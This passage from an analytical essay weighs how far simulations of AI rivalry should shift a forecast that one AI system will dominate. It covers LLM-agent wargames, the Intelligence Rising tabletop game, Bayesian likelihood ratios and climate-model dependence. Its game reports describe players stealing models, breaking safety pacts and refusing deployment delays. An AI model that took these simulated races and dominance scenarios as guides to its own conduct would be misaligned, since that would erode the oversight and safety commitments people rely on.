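The argument from resemblance therefore supports only modest conclusions, mostly about how current models behave. For example, they may tend not to back down once a conflict has started. Payne's models never made a concession, and GPT-4 never reached a peace agreement in WarAgent's standard runs of 1914. But some countries reached peace agreements when Hua and colleagues advised caution, so this tendency may depend on instructions that developers can change.

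### People at the table

Prompt format does not affect human players, and they can think of actions that no programmer listed. Researchers have long used human players, as in the Inter-Nation Simulation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about a race to build advanced AI, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

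Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years, in which a team chooses up to two actions of any kind and divides its research effort among AI projects. It can keep either choice secret. The team playing Tencent, for instance, might recruit researchers through its video games. A facilitator decides what the actions achieve, sometimes by rolling dice. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and whether it is safe also depends partly on dice.

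Often several teams reached this technology in the final turn, so the game ended with more than one winner. Companies usually sided with their home governments. Teams very often stole AI models or research secrets, and in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one party broke the agreement. In almost every game, the facilitators asked teams whether they wanted to delay deployment because of safety concerns, and no team did.

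The length of a turn could explain many of the frequent ties, which seem to favour multipolarity. The game can treat two companies as finishing together even if one succeeds in January and the other in November of the following year. In the LAD model, that 22-month lead would give the first system a decisive victory if an attack took six months. Leads between developers' public models are much shorter than two years, so the game cannot show whether they matter. Facilitators also sometimes introduced a breakthrough that several companies could use at once.

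Other patterns also came partly from the game's design. Players in government usually reacted to problems instead of preventing them, but the designers had set up the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments took the initiative. Early versions included other kinds of actors, and the designers found that they had little influence. Such actors may have little influence in reality too, but in the game they had few available actions because they could neither develop advanced AI nor directly govern it.

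At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. These players know the subject, which makes their decisions more realistic in some ways, but they have also read many of the same arguments about AI races and may act out what they already expect.

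This is a particular problem for the portrayal of China. Players usually made the Chinese government at least as careful about AI safety as the American one, and the facilitators wrote that they had become more accepting of China "winning" an AI race. But 21 of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, eight online and none in China. Many players were also more comfortable playing Western actors. The games are therefore better evidence of how these players imagine Chinese officials than of what Chinese officials would do.

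The same three people helped design the game, facilitated it and wrote up what they had learned. Their observations are not independent because they regularly exchanged lessons. They also had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. They give no counts for most of the patterns they report, so we can't convert "often" into a probability.

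The simulated race between AI companies reportedly produced some of the same patterns, including several winners and blocs along national lines. This would be better evidence if the two projects had found the patterns independently, but the rules of the language-model version tie each company's values to its government's, which makes national blocs more likely.

### What changes when the players change

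| Problem with rule-based models | With language models | With people |
|---|---|---|
| The modeller invents how rivals make decisions | Partly removed, but the wording of a prompt can decide the result | Removed, but players bring their own theories about states and AI |
| Rivals can take only the actions on a list | Usually remains | Removed, but a facilitator has to decide what each new action achieves |
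| The modeller sets the speed of growth, the effects of conquest and the length of a turn | Remains | Remains |
| Modellers already know the history they test against | Worse, because the training data contain it | Remains, because players may recognise the events |
| Results may depend on untested settings | Worse, because wording and choice of model matter too | Worse, because each game takes hours and researchers can play only a few |

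Rule-based models are still better for isolating the effect of a single rule, but language models and people are better for finding possibilities the modeller missed, such as a company breaking a safety agreement in secret. A researcher can then add such a possibility to a simpler model and study its effects.

Researchers could also run simulations on the same board with simple rules, then several different language models, then people making the decisions. If one AI system usually takes over in all these versions, the board's rules for growth and conquest are the likely cause, and researchers should try to measure how growth and conquest work in the real world. If the result changes with the players, they would need to find out much more about how the real rivals would make decisions.

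## How much should a simulation result change a forecast about AI rivalry?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that one AI system will eventually dominate all others, and then reads about a simulation in which one rival took over. That result supports the forecast only if it was more likely in a world heading for dominance than in one where several powers will last. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

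The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) uses American deaths in 2000 as an example. People aged 75 or over made up about 57% of those who died that year and 5.6% of those who survived it, giving a likelihood ratio of about 10. But a randomly chosen American of that age had only about an 8% chance of dying that year, because fewer than 1% of all Americans died.

The likelihood ratio multiplies the odds, which are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

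new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A forecast of 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Suppose the simulation would show dominance with probability 0.9 if the world tends toward dominance and 0.8 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, so a simulation that shows dominance raises the odds to about 1.69 and the forecast to about 63%.

### Where do the two probabilities come from?

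A forecaster has to estimate such probabilities by judging how closely the simulation's result depends on the real answer. Nobody can try a simulation on many finished AI rivalries, the way a doctor can try a medical test on many patients with and without the disease.

How much a simulation result should change a forecast depends on how likely the simulation is to be realistic and how often its rules produce dominance regardless. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the simulation resembles the real contest closely enough to give the right answer. Otherwise, its result is unrelated to the real contest, and its rules produce dominance eight times out of nine. The simulation then shows dominance with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.9 if the world is heading for dominance, and 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8 if it is not. A simulation that ends in dominance should therefore multiply the odds of real dominance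 by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Someone who disagrees with this ratio can say whether they think the simulation is more realistic or its rules are less biased towards dominance.

With the same two probabilities, a simulation that ended with several powers would change the forecast much more than one that ended in dominance. Its likelihood ratio would be 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and the forecast would fall from 60% to 43%. The forecaster gave dominance an 86% chance, so seeing it changes the forecast little. The two possible new forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, average exactly 60%, so nobody can expect running the simulation to raise the forecast on average.

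A surprising result should not change a forecast if it is equally likely under both hypotheses. If its probability is 0.02 under each, its ratio is 1. Most worlds in Köhler-Bußmeier and Störmer's version of Cederman's program barely consolidated, which was surprising. But the program's unusual parameter values could have produced that result whatever the real world is like, so its ratio is probably closer to 1 than to 0.5.

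### What would a ratio of 3 require?

A result with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the forecast from 60% to about 82%. If simulations unrelated to the real contest produced dominance eight times out of nine, a simulation would need a 64% chance of capturing the real contest well enough to give the right answer to reach that ratio. The required chance would fall to 50% if unrelated simulations produced dominance half the time, and to 29% if they produced it one time in five. A modeller can therefore make a result more informative by building a world in which dominance is hard to achieve, as well as by making the world more realistic.

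Such a simulation would have to let powers split, form alliances and copy one another's systems, so that either outcome could easily occur. It would also need a good record in out-of-sample tests. For example, it might show dominance in nine of ten rivalries that ended that way and in three of ten that did not. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.9/0.3 = 3, though with so few cases the estimate would be rough. Two more false alarms would lower it to 1.8.

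None of the state-system simulations has a record like this. Bennett's model produced a few very large states in Europe when the real Europe had many, which suggests that false alarms are common. Even a simulation with an excellent record on states should get a lower ratio for AI, because AI systems may grow, merge and copy themselves in ways that states cannot.

### When several simulations agree

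Five independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would have a joint ratio of 1.125^5, or about 1.80, and would raise the forecast from 60% to 73%. If the five programs were exact copies, the last four would add nothing and the forecast would rise only to 63%. Simulations that share a grid, realist rules and a common ancestor should normally put the forecast between 63% and 73%.

The forecast may be much closer to 63%. Suppose that all five share the assumptions that matter, so they either all resemble the real contest or all fail to, and that chance affects each one separately when they fail. With the same numbers as before, the probability that all five show dominance is about 0.60 if the world is heading toward dominance and 0.50 if not. The joint ratio is only 1.20, which gives a forecast of 64%.

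Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what agreement between models is worth. In the 1960s, long before de Marchi and Page recommended neighbourhoods of models, the biologist Richard Levins argued for trusting the results that such models share, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) reviews the debate that followed. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models may agree because of something they have in common rather than something true about the world. Jaakko Kuorikoski and colleagues argue more modestly that agreement can show that a result does not depend on one particular false assumption. Agreement makes the result more credible only if the models' main assumptions are reasonably realistic.

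*Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) compares models to people questioned about a murder. In one room, exactly one person saw the crime, and the detective doesn't know who. Each additional person who names the same suspect makes it more likely that the witness would name that suspect. In another room, everyone has promised to give the same answer, so there is no point in asking a second person.

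Nearly all simulated worlds in which states can merge but never split end with one state, whatever happens in reality, so that result should change a forecast about AI rivalry very little. Results from other simulations might justify a larger change, but only if at least one of those simulations is a good model of AI rivalry, and nobody knows whether any is.

In *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, Dethier is more optimistic about agreement between models as evidence. The joint likelihood ratio is the product of the separate ratios and a term for how well each hypothesis explains the similarity of the results. In Dethier's example, ten models each have a ratio of only 1.5, which is "not worth more than a mere mention" on one well-known scale. The product of the ten ratios is about 58. Even if shared errors explain the agreement five times as well as the truth does, the joint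 ratio is still about 12, which is strong evidence.

This argument works less well for weaker models. Ten results with a ratio of 1.125 each multiply to only 3.2, so the same fivefold discount would leave a joint ratio of 0.65, and the agreement would count slightly against dominance. A discount that large may be too harsh, but when results are very weak, even a little dependence between them can cancel their combined support.

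### How climate scientists measure dependence

Climate scientists have faced the same problem. Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues (2019), in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles*, note that research groups share literature, data, ways of representing physical processes, and even code. Parker (2011), in *When Climate Models Agree*, concluded that agreement among the climate models of the time did not by itself justify significantly more confidence in their predictions.

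Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, tried to measure the dependence among climate models by comparing the errors of 24 models in reproducing the climate of 1979 to 1999. After they removed the average error that the models shared, the 24 models provided as much information as about 7.5 to 9 independent models. When they left the shared error in, one of their two methods gave only three to four.

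For illustration, suppose 24 simulations of AI rivalry all showed dominance, each with a ratio of 1.125, and were as dependent as those climate models. Raising 1.125 to the power of the effective number gives a rough idea of the consequences:

| Effective number of simulations | Joint ratio | Forecast, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16.9 | 96% |
| 7.5 to 9 | 2.4 to 2.9 | 78% to 81% |
| 3 to 4 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 68% to 71% |

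The last row is probably the best guide, because an error that all the simulations share is exactly what a forecaster should worry about.

Including near-duplicate models can noticeably change a real forecast. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) estimates the probability that warming will exceed 2°C under a scenario of moderate emissions. The estimate was 0.72 with 13 selected models and 0.85 with all 24, including close relatives. The extra models raised the odds as much as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2.2 would have.

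In *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS) for regional applications*, Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues suggest counting each family of similar models once. This reduced 37 models with different names to 19. By that rule, Bremer and Mihalka's hexagonal model and the grid models descended from it might count as one. The cyberspace model by Brizhinev and colleagues would count separately, but it doesn't add support for permanent dominance, because its hegemons can fall to challengers.

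It is hard to decide what makes two models related. Harris points out that two broadly similar models may differ on the one process that matters, while two that look very different may treat it the same way. For AI rivalry, we may learn more from comparing two grids that differ only in whether powers can split than from comparing a grid with a board of hexagons when powers never split on either.

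Simulations played by different language models also don't give independent results. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) reports that a panel of 16 language models, answering questions with no single correct answer, was on average only as diverse as 1.69 independent voices, compared with 1.43 for one model answering the same question repeatedly. If 16 different models all let one AI company dominate a simulated race, a forecaster should therefore treat this as little more than one result.

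### Rules for weighing a new result

These rules cover the most common mistakes:

1. Define dominance before reading the result. Dethier shows that agreement cannot decide between hypotheses that overlap. If one power always ends up with more than 70% of all resources, the runs agree equally well that it gets more than half and that it gets more than 60%.
2. Write down both probabilities before reading the result too. People who already know how a simulation ended easily persuade themselves that it could hardly have ended otherwise if they were right.
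3. Give all the runs of one program a single likelihood ratio. Someone who treated 50 runs as independent results with a ratio of 1.125 would go from 60% to 99.8%. More runs don't make the program more realistic.
4. Leave the forecast alone if the rules guarantee the result. Both probabilities are then 1, and so is the ratio.
5. Allow for results that nobody published. If a team would have reported only runs that ended in an empire, a published empire was almost certain to be what readers saw, whichever hypothesis is true.
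6. Check whether the forecast already includes the simulation's reasoning. A forecaster may have chosen 60% partly because winners tend to gain strength from winning. A program built on the same idea then provides little new evidence.

### Using a simulation without changing the headline forecast

A simulation can show a forecaster what to measure. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, for example, the chance of a single winner depends heavily on how far the second AI system is behind the first. Suppose a forecaster who gives a single winner a 60% chance studies the model and decides that the chance is 90% if the lag is long and 30% if it is short. If the forecaster thinks the two equally likely, the overall forecast stays at 60%, but it now depends on the lag, which researchers can investigate. A measurement three times as probable under a long lag as under a short one would raise the forecast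 to 75%.

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three people with excellent forecasting records, and used the interviews to develop 75 questions whose answers would substantially change the interviewees' views on AI risk. They then estimated how informative each answer would be. Modellers could suggest questions for a list like this, such as how quickly a thief could put a stolen AI system to use.

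Simulations can also show that a forecaster's range is too narrow. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) discusses climate models, which scientists cannot reliably rank or combine into a single projection, and describes an approach that treats each credible model as possibly correct. After seeing how much the Lag-Attack-Defense model's result depends on the lag, someone who puts the chance of dominance between 55% and 65% might realise that nobody can be so precise. Their range should be much wider, though its midpoint might not change.

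A result that disappears when a modeller changes one assumption can be especially useful because it reveals a hidden premise. Houkes and colleagues describe a case from research on how scientists share information. AnneMarie Borg and colleagues rebuilt a well-known simulation in a different form, failed to get the same result, and identified the assumptions responsible. A modeller might find that one AI system dominates only when it captures its rivals' chips. A forecaster might then notice that several arguments for dominance depend on captured chips, and that they had counted the same premise more than once in reaching 60%.

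### Base rates and direct evidence

Forecasters disagree about AI rivalry by far more than one simulation could resolve. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the question *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) at one point had a combined forecast of 50% from 54 people, with a range from 17% to 74%. Moving someone from 17% to 74% would take a likelihood ratio of about 14, which is equivalent to about 22 independent simulation results with a ratio of 1.125 each.

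Historical base rates deserve somewhat more weight than a typical simulation, because they record what happened to real powers. For example, a forecaster might think it equally likely that 80% or 50% of systems of states end in hegemony. If an invented record showed six hegemonies in eight independent systems, the forecaster's probability of hegemony in the next system would rise from 65% to 72%. That change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which is more than one weak simulation provides but less than three independent ones would. Both historical records and simulations of states should be given a lower ratio when the forecast is about AI systems.

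Expert opinion can draw on many kinds of evidence, but it may overlap with the simulations. Respondents to *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations survey, expected governments and markets to adopt competing standards for advanced AI. Experts who learned about rivalry from realist theory share some assumptions with simulations that follow realist rules, so a forecaster who counts both may count some of the same reasoning twice.

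Direct evidence about AI systems can change the forecast much more than a simulation result. Public models from the leading developers have been close in ability since 2024. Suppose a forecaster thinks such a close race had a probability of 0.5 if one system will eventually dominate and 0.8 if several will last. The ratio is 0.625, which lowers a 60% forecast of dominance to 48%. These probabilities are judgements too, and unreleased models could be further apart, but researchers can keep measuring the gap and update the forecast as it changes.

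Such measurements can also change how much weight an existing simulation deserves. If researchers found that AI developers gain strength, split and form alliances much as the simulated powers do, the chance that the simulation resembles the real contest might rise from 10% to 40%. The simulation's result would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.75 instead of 1.125, and would raise a 60% forecast to 72% instead of 63%.
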